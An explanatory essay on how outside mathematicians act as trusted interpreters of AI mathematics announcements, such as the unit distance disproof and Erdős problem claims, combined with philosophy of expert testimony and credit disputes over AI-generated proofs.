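# Trusted domain experts as interpreters of AI milestones

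## Who interprets AI milestones, and what they are asked to judge

A trusted interpreter of AI milestones is a scientist outside the AI companies whose reading of an AI result other people adopt because they cannot check the result themselves. AI companies now announce findings in mathematics, physics and biology that only specialists can follow, so everyone else, including journalists and government ministers, has to rely on those specialists to judge whether a finding is right and whether it matters. Most of the documented cases come from mathematics, where within about a year AI systems went from finding forgotten papers to proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers posed in 1859.

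### One announcement, from the company to the public

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026), the company that makes ChatGPT, announced under the label "Milestone" that one of its unreleased models had settled the unit distance problem, which the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem asks how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. In an example from Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, nine dots an inch apart in a row give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives twelve. Erdős found that a grid with carefully chosen spacing does slightly better, with about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. The term C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely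 many values of n, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014, which beats the grids once n is large enough.

OpenAI staff had given the model the conjecture about two weeks earlier, and they then contacted mathematicians privately. Two of them asked Daniel Litt, of the University of Toronto, to check the proof because he knew the number theory in it. Timothy Gowers, of Cambridge and the Collège de France, misunderstood the news on a video call and spent the evening believing that the model had proved Erdős's conjecture. He learned from an email the next morning that the model had disproved it. He was relieved, because he could more easily imagine a machine stumbling on a counterexample than having the major new idea that a proof seemed to need. He tells the story in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and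 colleagues, 2026), a companion paper in which nine mathematicians give a shortened proof and then a signed reflection each. According to Scientific American, they wrote it without OpenAI's direct involvement, but outsiders had seen only an edited version of the model's train of thought, not its original output.

OpenAI's announcement linked to the companion paper and quoted four of its authors, including Gowers, who called the result "a milestone in AI mathematics". The next day, Scientific American quoted Gowers from the paper and spoke to Litt directly. Smithsonian magazine then reused Litt's quotation from Scientific American and quoted Noga Alon, a Princeton combinatorialist, from the companion paper. By 31 May, the Chinese reporter 南 (2026), in *OpenAI模型推翻80年的数学经典猜想，引发学界震动*, was citing the Wall Street Journal for Gowers's verdict.

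Some of the press also gave readers reasons to believe these particular experts. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Claims General-Purpose AI Solved an 80-Year Mathematical Problem* noted that one of the nine, Thomas Bloom, had publicly attacked an earlier OpenAI claim. Because he had criticised the company seven months before, his support was more credible than that of someone who had never done so.

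### The terms, and four neighbouring roles

An AI milestone is a result from an AI system that someone presents as showing a new level of ability. A capability claim is a statement about what an AI system can do, rather than about one result it produced. OpenAI's announcement contained both. The company reported a theorem and claimed that a model able to hold such a long argument together would be useful in biology, engineering and medicine. The nine mathematicians had checked the theorem, but the geometry proof gave them no way to check the claim about those other fields.

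A domain expert is a scientist recognised in the field a result belongs to, who need not know how AI systems work. Domain experts become trusted interpreters when other people adopt their reading of a milestone, and they lose that role if they join an AI company. Jacob Tsimerman of Toronto commented on the unit distance proof as an outsider in May 2026. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reported that he announced in July that he was leaving academia for OpenAI, on the day he received the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics.

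Readers easily confuse interpreters with four other kinds of people who comment on the same events. One is the AI researcher, who knows how the system works and often what the staff tried before it succeeded, but who frequently works for the company that built it. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, is an example.

A professional evaluator tests systems under fixed conditions and counts failures as well as successes. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each of 68 open problems, with $300 and 72 hours per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four models solved none. Nobody can work out a success rate like this from a single proof, however well they understand it. Epoch still needed an interpreter's judgement to build the test. It asked Bloom to pick the problems that were both significant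 and difficult, and called the method highly subjective.

Forecasters assign dates or probabilities to future events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that a week before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. Science journalists choose which experts to call and put their answers into plain words, so they have considerable influence over who counts as trusted.

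People sometimes move from one role to another. Gowers was forecasting when he wrote in the companion paper that he did not expect progress in AI mathematics to level off soon.

### The people who recur

- Terence Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles, is arguably the best-known living mathematician. He predicted in 2014 that computers would one day check mathematicians' papers, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026), and he now comments on AI results on his blog and has worked with Google DeepMind on some of his own.
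- Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, runs a group at Cambridge that works on automatic theorem proving, so he has thought about machine mathematics for longer than most of his colleagues.
- Thomas Bloom, of the University of Manchester, runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, and is usually the first person journalists and companies turn to about them.
- Daniel Litt, an algebraic geometer, checks AI proofs and writes about what they mean for his profession.
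- Martin Hairer won the Fields Medal in 2014 for work on equations with random terms, and helped to set First Proof, a February 2026 test of AI on research questions.
- Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, has spent years persuading mathematicians to let computers check their proofs. He is open about his enthusiasm: in Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), a post on his blog, he described himself as extremely excited by AI while many of his colleagues were upset.
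- Kit Yates, a mathematical biologist at the University of Bath, explains results to the public on BBC Radio 4's *Inside Science*. He stands one link further down the chain than the others: his account of the Riemann proof in Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, relied on checks that other people had run.

### The five questions

People who ask an expert "is this a big deal?" are asking five questions at once. To see how much these questions differ, suppose a company announces that its model has proved a forty-year-old conjecture about networks. The proof is thirty pages long and draws heavily on probability theory.

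1. Is the result correct? A probabilist can go through the thirty pages line by line and find out, and may never have heard of the conjecture before.
2. Is it new? That takes somebody who knows the old literature. An engineer may have proved the same statement in 1987 under another name, and the probabilist who passed every line would have no reason to notice.
3. How much of it did the machine do? The proof contains no answer. Somebody has to see the prompts, the failed attempts and the edits that staff made, and the company holds all of those.
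4. How hard was it? A network theorist knows who tried, for how long and with which tools. The conjecture may have lasted forty years because twenty good people failed, or because nobody cared.
5. What does it imply about present and future ability? Here the useful facts are how many other conjectures the model attempted, what each attempt cost and how last year's model did. If it tried four hundred and solved one, that changes the picture, and neither the probabilist nor the network theorist would know.

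In the unit distance paper, the mathematicians divided up the judging in much this way and were candid about it. Litt quickly satisfied himself that the proof was correct, but left its interest for geometry to people who knew the subject better. Alon had heard Erdős lecture on the problem many times and could say who had worked on it. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard, who had never heard of the problem, noticed that the model's paper failed to credit closely related earlier work. She also warned that readers can learn nothing from one success about the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Victor Wang declined to comment on where AI is heading. Outsiders could hardly have established for themselves how much the model contributed, but Alon and colleagues state that it generated the mathematics in one go and that people then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

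Gowers wrote that he lacked the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail, and would instead offer tentative thoughts on AI's abilities. Nevertheless, his comment was the one that Scientific American and Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) both carried. It was reasonable to quote him, since he was judging the importance of the result, which he is well placed to do. But readers who took his comment as confirmation that the proof was correct were relying on the wrong member of the group.

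### Lean, and the problems that serve as yardsticks

For the first question, mathematicians increasingly use Lean, which Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes as a programming language and proof assistant. In this process, called formal verification, a person or machine writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof as code. A small core program, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows by the rules of logic from the axioms or from something already proved. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, notes that a person could in theory do the same by hand, but that there are so many steps that computers are needed in practice.

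Lean comes with a library, Mathlib, of results it has already checked, and new proofs can build on them. If a proof needs a result that Mathlib lacks, somebody has to prove that result in Lean too. Epoch AI reports that the unit distance proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because it used one deep theorem that Mathlib did not yet contain.

People still have work to do after Lean accepts a proof. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard warns that AI-written Lean code needs its own tests. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), Torres wants to know four things: whether the formal statement means the same as the informal one, whether the code runs, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. Laypeople can't check any of this, and most mathematicians don't.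 Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, admits in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that his own belief in Lean-checked results is "basically an appeal to authority".

The Erdős problems are questions that Paul Erdős posed across more than a thousand papers, often with a cash prize attached. Bloom began collecting them for his own use in 2023, at erdosproblems.com. By September 2026 the site listed 1,217 problems, of which 652 were unsolved. AI companies took to the site because nowhere else had so many open questions ready to try. The problems range from neglected curiosities to questions at the centre of a field, so a claim to have solved one gives little indication of how hard it was. According to The Decoder, Bloom also had to explain in October 2025 that "open" on the site meant only that he himself knew of no solution.

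The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest of six problems for the world's best secondary-school students. In July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six, which few mathematicians had expected so soon. But Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers, and Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reports that the result left open whether the models could do research. First Proof tested this with ten research-level questions, chosen so that the answers were unlikely to be in the models' training data. The models solved more than half within a week, with varying amounts of human help.

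The seven Millennium Prize problems are at the far end. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected them in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each solution. One is the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how closely the prime numbers follow their expected average spacing. Mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that assume it. Another problem is whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, always have well-behaved solutions.

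### October 2025 to November 2026

- October 2025: An OpenAI vice-president writes that GPT-5 has solved ten unsolved Erdős problems; Bloom calls this "a dramatic misrepresentation", in the wording of Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math*, because the solutions were already in the literature.
- 4 January 2026: Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had left university, reach a solution to Erdős Problem 728 with GPT-5.2 Pro, by Quanta Magazine's account.
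- January 2026: A team led by Google DeepMind reports solving four problems from Bloom's site and finding forgotten solutions to nine more.
- February 2026: AI models solve over half of the First Proof questions.
- May 2026: Price and Barreto publish a solution to Erdős Problem 1196, with Tao among their co-authors.
- 20 May 2026: OpenAI announces the disproof of the unit distance conjecture.
- July 2026: OpenAI times a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, more than fifty years old, to the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, as told in Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*.
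- 1 August 2026: OpenAI announces ten more results from its Astra model, including solutions to three Erdős problems.
- September 2026: OpenAI releases a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and Smithsonian magazine reports a dispute over who deserves the credit.
- 6 October 2026: OpenAI releases 722 mathematics papers in one day, which Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, had at first ranked as arguably the most earth-shattering event in the subject's history.
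- 20 November 2026: Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announces a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with its model Claude and written as 17 million lines of Lean, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.
- 21 November 2026: The Lean and Mathlib communities declare "full confidence" that the proof is correct, in a statement that appears in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

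## When a layperson is right to trust an expert

A newspaper reader who believes that the unit distance proof is correct because Daniel Litt checked it is using an old form of argument, the argument from expert authority. It runs as follows:

1. The speaker is an expert in field F.
2. The claim belongs to F.
3. The speaker is sincere and unbiased.
4. Other experts in F do not disagree.
5. So the listener should believe the claim.

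An honest expert whose colleagues all agree can still be wrong, so the premises don't make the conclusion certain. They only give the listener a reason to believe the claim until something turns up against it. In *On a Razor's Edge*, Walton (2014) pairs this kind of argument with critical questions and concludes that listeners do better to question expert opinion than to accept or reject it on trust alone. With AI milestones, a listener who asks such questions can often become satisfied of the speaker's expertise, honesty and standing among colleagues. The premise most likely to be false is that the claim belongs to the speaker's field, because people seldom ask only whether a proof is right.

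### Why deferring can be reasonable

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) argued that if a layperson has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe a claim, then the layperson has a good reason to believe it too. This holds even if the layperson has not done the research, could never do it, and would not understand the expert's evidence on seeing it. Otherwise, Hardwig argued, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and its members would become less rational as the society learned more.

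Hardwig concluded that a rational layperson usually should not make up his own mind on a matter where experts have an opinion. The layperson may raise an objection, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether it is any good, so he may have to drop it while it still looks good to him. Hardwig allowed him to refuse to defer if he has grounds to think that the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. If the experts are divided, the layperson should suspend belief or admit that he is choosing a side without a rational basis.

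Hardwig also held that B's reasons are not evidence for p, because the case for p is no stronger after B learns that A has evidence for it. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* disputes this, but a newspaper reader doesn't need to settle the question. Her belief depends on the expert's check either way, and if Litt had missed an error, everybody who relied on him would have missed it too.

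### Who counts as an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, defines an expert as somebody who has many true beliefs about a field and the skill to work out true answers to new questions in it. A layperson can't check this directly, because she would need to know the true answers herself. She can check the expert's reputation, but it may be undeserved. Goldman (2018) proposed defining expertise by what experts can do for laypeople with their special knowledge or skill. This definition fits interpreters well, because their job is to answer other people's questions.

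Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, ranks people by expertise, using criteria that anyone with a secondary education and a web browser can apply. Laypeople are at the bottom. Above them come people with a science degree, then scientists with doctorates in other fields, then outsiders with a relevant skill, such as a statistician judging the statistics in a medical paper. Next come people with a doctorate in the field, then those who regularly publish in it, then those whose findings colleagues build on, and finally the field's leaders, who can be recognised by their major prizes. Anderson gives the last three groups much more weight than the rest.

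This ranking puts a Fields medallist at the top in his own area and near the bottom in machine learning. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) go further and argue that scientists speaking outside their specialism have no more authority than any other citizen. They also argue that people become experts through long experience among those who do the work, with or without certificates. Their best-known case is the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in north-west England, where radioactive fallout from Chernobyl landed in 1986. The farmers knew things the government's scientists did not about how sheep and rainwater behave on the hills, but the scientists were reluctant to listen.

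Collins and Evans call the farmers' knowledge contributory expertise, which means knowing enough to add something to the field. Someone with interactional expertise knows enough to hold an interesting conversation with the people who work in a field, but can't do their work. A sociologist may acquire it by spending a long time among physicists.

Anderson's ranking can go wrong in AI mathematics, as it did with the farmers. Liam Price had left university when he and Kevin Barreto used a model to solve an Erdős problem. The ranking would class him as a layperson, yet he probably knows more than most professors about getting a model to work on such a problem.

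### Honest, and answerable to colleagues

Financial interests can bias an expert's judgement even when she is honest. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Who pays an expert is also among the easiest things for a layperson to find out.

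Anderson adds other warning signs, such as faking data, quoting people out of context and falsely accusing opponents. She also wants experts to answer to their colleagues. Someone who announces a finding to the press before making the case to other experts fails that test. OpenAI passed it in May 2026 by showing the unit distance proof to mathematicians before announcing it.

Laypeople can judge part of a technical dispute this way. In Anderson's example, a man who denies evolution says that no fossils link one species to another. A palaeontologist lists a series of them, from a four-legged land animal to the modern whale, and the man just repeats that there are none. A listener who knows nothing about whales can see that he hasn't answered. If he had replied that two of the animals were reptiles, he would have been wrong, but the listener could not have detected the error this way.

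Most people who know a subject well have some stake in it, so strictly requiring experts to be unbiased would rule out nearly everyone. A layperson can allow for an expert's interest if she knows which way it is likely to bias him. Goldman points out that she is worse off when a whole profession shares the same interest, because comparing its members won't reveal it.

### Counting the experts who agree

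It seems obvious that ten experts are better than one. Goldman shows with some elementary probability that they may not be. Let H be the claim, X the event that one expert believes it, and Y the event that another does. The first expert's belief supports H to the extent that she is more likely to hold it if H is true than if H is false, which is the ratio P(X | H) / P(X | not-H). When both believe H, the ratio becomes

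[P(X | H) / P(X | not-H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not-H)].

The right-hand bracket contains everything the second expert adds. If he believes whatever she believes, both of its terms are 1 and he adds nothing. He also adds nothing if he follows her only 80% of the time but is just as likely to do so when she is wrong as when she is right.

Suppose a mathematician accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of flawed ones. A reader who began with even odds should be 90% confident in a proof once she accepts it, and no more confident after fifty other people repeat her verdict without checking the proof. Now suppose a colleague reads the proof himself. Of the proofs she accepts, he agrees with 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the flawed ones. If he agrees with her on this one, the odds that it is correct rise from 9:1 to 27:1, and the reader can be about 96% confident.

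The nine signatures on the companion paper represent fewer than nine independent checks of the unit distance proof, because Gowers, who signed it, could not assess the proof in detail. The newspapers that repeated his opinion added no further checks.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but he argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it makes an illegitimate assumption. Followers do add evidence in at least one kind of case. If a novice knows nothing about an expert, and learns that several sensible people chose to follow her after comparing her with her rivals, the novice has learned something about the expert's reliability. This doesn't help much with a famous mathematician, whom the novice already had reason to think reliable.

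Anderson advises laypeople to check whether experts agree by looking for reviews of the published research, surveys of experts, and reports by leading scientific bodies, and to suspend judgement until a consensus exists. These sources are easy to find on climate change. One literature survey she cites found that 75% of papers endorsed or assumed human-caused warming and none rejected it. But there is usually no literature to survey on the day of an AI announcement.

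Collins and Evans observe that politics moves faster than scientific agreement, so officials may have to act before scientists agree. They also observe that scientists just outside the small group working on a question tend to become certain sooner than the group itself, because they hear simplified accounts of the dispute. A listener who hears only from these outsiders may think the matter is settled. Formal verification can shorten the wait, as it did in November 2026, when the Lean community backed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after its announcement. But it only settles whether a result is correct.

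### An official chooses between two geometers

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use when experts disagree: the arguments they give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge them (including their formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Suppose a company announces that its model has proved a conjecture about how tightly identical shapes can fill space, and nobody has yet formalized the proof in Lean. One geometer, Obi, says the proof is complete. Another, Lund, says a step on page 14 works only for arrangements that repeat at regular intervals, while the conjecture covers all arrangements. An official with a history degree has to decide whether her minister should praise the result in a speech.

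The official can't judge page 14, but she can follow the exchange. Obi replies that a lemma on page 9 deals with the other arrangements. Lund answers that the lemma holds only in two dimensions, and Obi repeats that the proof is complete. Goldman would count this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that Lund knows the matter better. Obi is much more fluent than Lund on television, but the official should ignore that, because training can produce fluency without knowledge.

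Six other mathematicians support Obi and two support Lund. The official checks their reasons and finds that five of the six just link to Obi's post. Lund's two supporters have each worked through page 14, and one has built an arrangement for which the step fails, so their opinions count for more than those of the six.

Obi has the better credentials, including a major prize. The official asks two geometers who have taken no side, and both say Lund wrote the standard paper on non-repeating arrangements. So Lund ranks higher on the point in dispute, even though Obi ranks higher in geometry as a whole.

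Both have interests that could bias them. The company paid Obi for advice last year, and Lund has campaigned against AI in his department and would enjoy finding a gap. Knowing this helps her little unless she has reason to think one interest is much stronger than the other.

The last thing the official can check is their track records. Goldman argues that a novice can judge these because a question only experts can answer today may become one that anyone can answer later. For example, only an astronomer can say now whether Santa Fe will see an eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell. Similarly, the official can see whether authors have withdrawn a proof. Obi has vouched for three earlier AI proofs, and the authors withdrew one. Lund objected to two others, and in both cases the authors admitted the gap. Five cases are too few to prove much, but they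 support the same conclusion as the other evidence.

The official should lean towards Lund and advise the minister to wait. If Obi then produced the missing argument and Lund's supporters accepted it, she should change her mind. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that philosophers should give up the problem as Goldman framed it. A modest lean is enough for her to decide about the speech, even though clues like these might leave her far from knowing who is right. In a case with less helpful facts, she would have no basis for leaning either way.

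### Does the claim belong to the field?

Now suppose the minister asks Obi and Lund whether AI will be doing most mathematical research in two years. Both have firm views. The official has much less to go on than before, because their prizes and papers are in geometry and their colleagues are no better placed to answer. The official can mainly consider their interests and any record they have of making such predictions.

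In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) defines epistemic trespassers as people who are competent in one field but pass judgement in another where they are not. His leading example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel prizes for chemistry and peace and then promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Ballantyne argues that an expert needs enough of the relevant evidence and enough skill to interpret it. He focuses on "hybridized questions", which require evidence or skills from two or more fields. Researchers can easily trespass on these without noticing, because part of the question falls within their own field.

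A number theorist who says that a proof is right is speaking within her field. When she says what models will do in two years, she is answering a question that is partly about number theory and partly about AI. She knows what research in number theory demands, but she may not know how often the model fails, how much it costs, or whether the methods behind its recent improvement will keep working.

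Ballantyne considers three defences that a trespasser might offer. The first is that the other field has no relevant evidence, perhaps because nobody fully understands how these models work, but failure rates and costs are relevant even without that understanding. The second is that her own evidence settles the matter, but one proof can't establish what future systems will do. The third, and best, is that her skills carry over, since mathematicians are trained to reason carefully.

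Ballantyne concludes that skills help less the further people move from where they learned them, and that people who lack knowledge of a field often can't tell that they are doing badly in it. In a 1941 psychology experiment that Ballantyne describes, schoolboys shot at an underwater target. Those who had first learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the target's depth, but the new task was very close to the old one. In a 1991 study of how people interpret documents about a battle in the American Revolution, historians of other periods did better than secondary-school students but worse than specialists in American history.

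This suggests that mathematicians are worth hearing on which kinds of problem AI might solve next, but less worth hearing on dates or jobs. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley think that trespassers can use the defence from skills more often than most philosophers have recognised, but that they must have a good sense of when to defer and to whom. Gowers, who runs a group working on automatic theorem proving, has a better claim to this defence than a number theorist who first used a chatbot last month.

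Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting*, a blog post attacking Ballantyne, asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. The worry is fair here, because AI companies would like to be treated as the only experts on the future of AI. But Ballantyne defines a field by its questions, and expertise by evidence and skill, so a job at an AI company doesn't by itself make anyone an expert on what comes next. He also objects only to outsiders holding confident opinions on a question, not to their looking into it.

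A better reply for mathematicians is that AI researchers can't judge the mathematics either. An engineer may know that a model solved one problem in four hundred but not how hard that problem was. Nobody is expert in the whole claim, so requiring that expertise would disqualify the engineer as well as the number theorist.

The reply is correct, but it doesn't make the number theorist's forecast any more reliable. It gives the listener a reason to distrust a confident forecast from either of them alone. They may do better together. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, whose team measured 300,000 events to find 47 of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number, and none could have done the theoretical work that the result might call for. Readers could still rely on the paper because each part had someone competent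 to vouch for it.

The number theorist can likewise vouch for the problem's difficulty, and the engineer for the number of attempts and their cost. According to Collins and Evans, two groups can combine their knowledge if just one has interactional expertise in the other's field, and that group must then take responsibility for combining it properly. A mathematician who has worked closely with AI researchers could do this. But neither field teaches how to get from "this problem was hard, and the model solved it cheaply" to "models will do most research in two years". Only a record of successful predictions would show that a person can make that inference.

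In the meantime, the number theorist can limit her claim. Ballantyne notes that experts can stay within their field by speaking conditionally. The number theorist might say that if next year's models can sustain arguments ten times as long, certain problems in number theory will come within reach. The listener has good reason to believe this conditional claim, but should ask someone else how long the models' arguments are likely to get.

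## Whether a result is correct, new and the machine's own work

Somebody could in principle determine on the day of an announcement whether a result is correct, whether it is new and how much of it the machine did, because all three questions are about the past. In practice, correctness can be much easier to check than the machine's contribution. Strangers verified a 17-million-line proof overnight in November 2026, but nobody outside OpenAI can say for certain how its model came to solve the Navier–Stokes problem two months earlier.

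### Ten Erdős problems that already had solutions

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. He said the problems had been open for decades, and colleagues repeated the claim. Most readers would have concluded that the model had proved ten new theorems.

On Thomas Bloom's website, "open" meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had turned up papers he had missed, so it had "found solutions" only in the sense of locating existing ones. The Decoder points out that Sébastien Bubeck, who knew what the model had contributed, used the same ambiguous phrase.

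Bloom objected on X at once. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, mocked OpenAI for believing its own hype. The OpenAI researchers deleted most of the posts and admitted the mistake. Hassabis and LeCun both worked for competitors of OpenAI, and they gave the correction a far larger audience than Bloom could have. But they could comment without looking up any papers, so a reader who counted three critics probably had only one independent source, which is Goldman's point about experts who follow each other.

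Bloom could correct the claim quickly, and without doing any mathematics, because he had written the label. Asking him one question beforehand would have prevented the mistake.

The search itself was useful. Terence Tao thought at the time that AI would help mathematicians soonest with chores like this, especially where the relevant papers are scattered or use different terms for the same thing. Somebody has to do such a search before calling any result new, but the people announcing GPT-5's search had mistaken it for a discovery.

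### New theorems built from older ideas

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results from its Astra model. These were a harder case because the theorems were new. But OpenAI also said that the problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade", which is a claim about the recent history of ten specialist fields.

One of the ten was about groups. A group is a collection of objects, such as the rotations of a cube, with a rule for combining any two of them. It is "sofic" if simpler groups can closely approximate it in a particular way. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic, and Astra's proof shows that at least one is not. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was stunned, then read the proof as he would have read a colleague's. He and others found that its key step combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019.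 Andreas Thom of Dresden, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, summarised the argument on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for researchers, and called it "creative and at the same time elementary".

Another result improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can fill a box in a thousand or more dimensions. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University recognised its central argument as one he and a collaborator had published in 2016. OpenAI's paper presented the argument as the model's own. Miller told Scientific American that this looked systematic and deliberate (*OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*).

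All this took days to come out, and by then the news had spread widely. The paper was nearly 250 pages long and covered ten unrelated problems, so no single reader could have assessed all of it. Willison (2026) noted in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI had also released Lean code for the results. However, Lean code doesn't show who thought of a step. A search for matching words won't find a borrowed argument either, since the argument may appear in new notation and for a new purpose. The people best placed to spot these ideas had worked with them for years, and two of them had written the papers the ideas came from.

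Miller had an obvious interest in getting credit, so a cautious reader might discount what he said, but Thom had the same interest and praised the proof. In any case, a specialist can compare the 2016 paper with OpenAI's. Miller's charge that OpenAI acted deliberately is much harder to check, and Fournier-Facio took a milder view. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas in the paper, and he blamed "the big PR machine" for the announcement.

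OpenAI changed the sentence about a decade without progress. Although the complaint had been about credit, a spokesperson told Scientific American that the company took responsibility for the correctness of the results, was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians, and would make small updates to the paper that week.

Human mathematicians also build new theorems out of published ideas, and nobody thinks less of them if they acknowledge it. The soficity theorem was new even though its main ingredients weren't. If an announcement calls a result "new" without specifying whether its main ingredients are also new, most readers will assume they are.

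### What the Olympiad graders could vouch for

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a gold-medal score for an unreleased model at the July 2025 Olympiad. OpenAI recruited three former Olympiad medallists to mark its model's answers and settled each score once all three agreed. The Olympiad's own coordinators marked Google DeepMind's answers, using the same criteria they used for the students. DeepMind's marks deserved more trust at first because OpenAI had chosen its own examiners. But OpenAI's proofs were short, and once it had posted them, any good Olympiad coach could check them.

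Neither set of graders could confirm how the models had produced the answers. Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, said the organisation "cannot validate the methods", including how much computing power the companies had used, whether people had helped, and whether anyone could reproduce the results.

To explain why this mattered, Tao asked readers on the social network Mastodon to imagine changing the rules for a human team. The organisers might give the students days instead of hours, or let them use textbooks, the internet and proof-checking software. The team leader might rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, give hints when the students got stuck, let all six work together and hand in only their best answer. If they did badly, the leader might withdraw them without anyone hearing about it. Students who would miss a bronze medal under the normal rules might win gold under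 some of these changes. Tao concluded that people should be wary of comparing AI systems with students, or with each other, unless somebody other than the competitors had set the conditions.

Choosing the best of several attempts makes a large difference by itself. A contestant with a 30% chance of solving a problem has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.7⁶) of solving it at least once in six independent attempts. To benefit, the contestant would also have to recognise which attempt was right. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins, wrote in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* that models often work this way, generating many solutions and grading their own work. She also reported that the AI models then on sale had failed to produce one completely correct solution in a parallel contest. The unreleased models might have done better because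 they were much more capable or because the companies ran them under much more generous conditions, and outsiders couldn't tell how much each contributed.

Formal proofs didn't remove the difficulty. Harmonic, a start-up, posted Lean proofs for five of the six problems, so there was little doubt that they were correct. But Riehl noted that the questions had to be specially written for such systems, which then needed days to answer them. Models have since proved far harder theorems, and doubts about whether they can solve Olympiad problems are out of date, but Tao's point about conditions also applies to the later results. When OpenAI released its ten proofs in August 2026, it included a document in which the model reconstructed how it had found each one, but Willison complained that the prompts were missing.

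### The Navier–Stokes dispute

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations can "blow up", meaning that the fluid speed they predict becomes infinite at some point after a finite time. The night before, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematics professor at New York University, had published his own related results and a statement accusing OpenAI of rushing to pursue an approach it had learned about from him.

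The two sides agree on much of the chronology. Buckmaster had been working for almost a year with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who would announce the Riemann proof that November. They used both Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. Their published work covered several simpler systems, including the Euler equations, which describe frictionless fluids and which specialists see as a step towards Navier–Stokes. OpenAI says its staff heard on 1 September that somebody had resolved two Millennium Prize problems, and then set the new model to work on all the open ones. Roughly 10,000 agents, copies of a model working in parallel, reached a proof in about 88 hours. Translating it into Lean took another 17 hours. OpenAI then contacted the pair.

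*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes both sides at length. Buckmaster says he asked when OpenAI had sent its first prompt, and that staff eventually agreed it was after information about his work had reached them. When he also asked whether the model had trained on the Codex sessions that held all the pair's drafts, they told him it had not looked up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer. OpenAI offered to wait for him to publish, or to let him write the paper on its own result, but it would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because of its rivalry with Anthropic. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, Buckmaster alleges that Bubeck pushed for this exclusion and, when Buckmaster threatened to go public, asked him, "Why would you ruin your career?"

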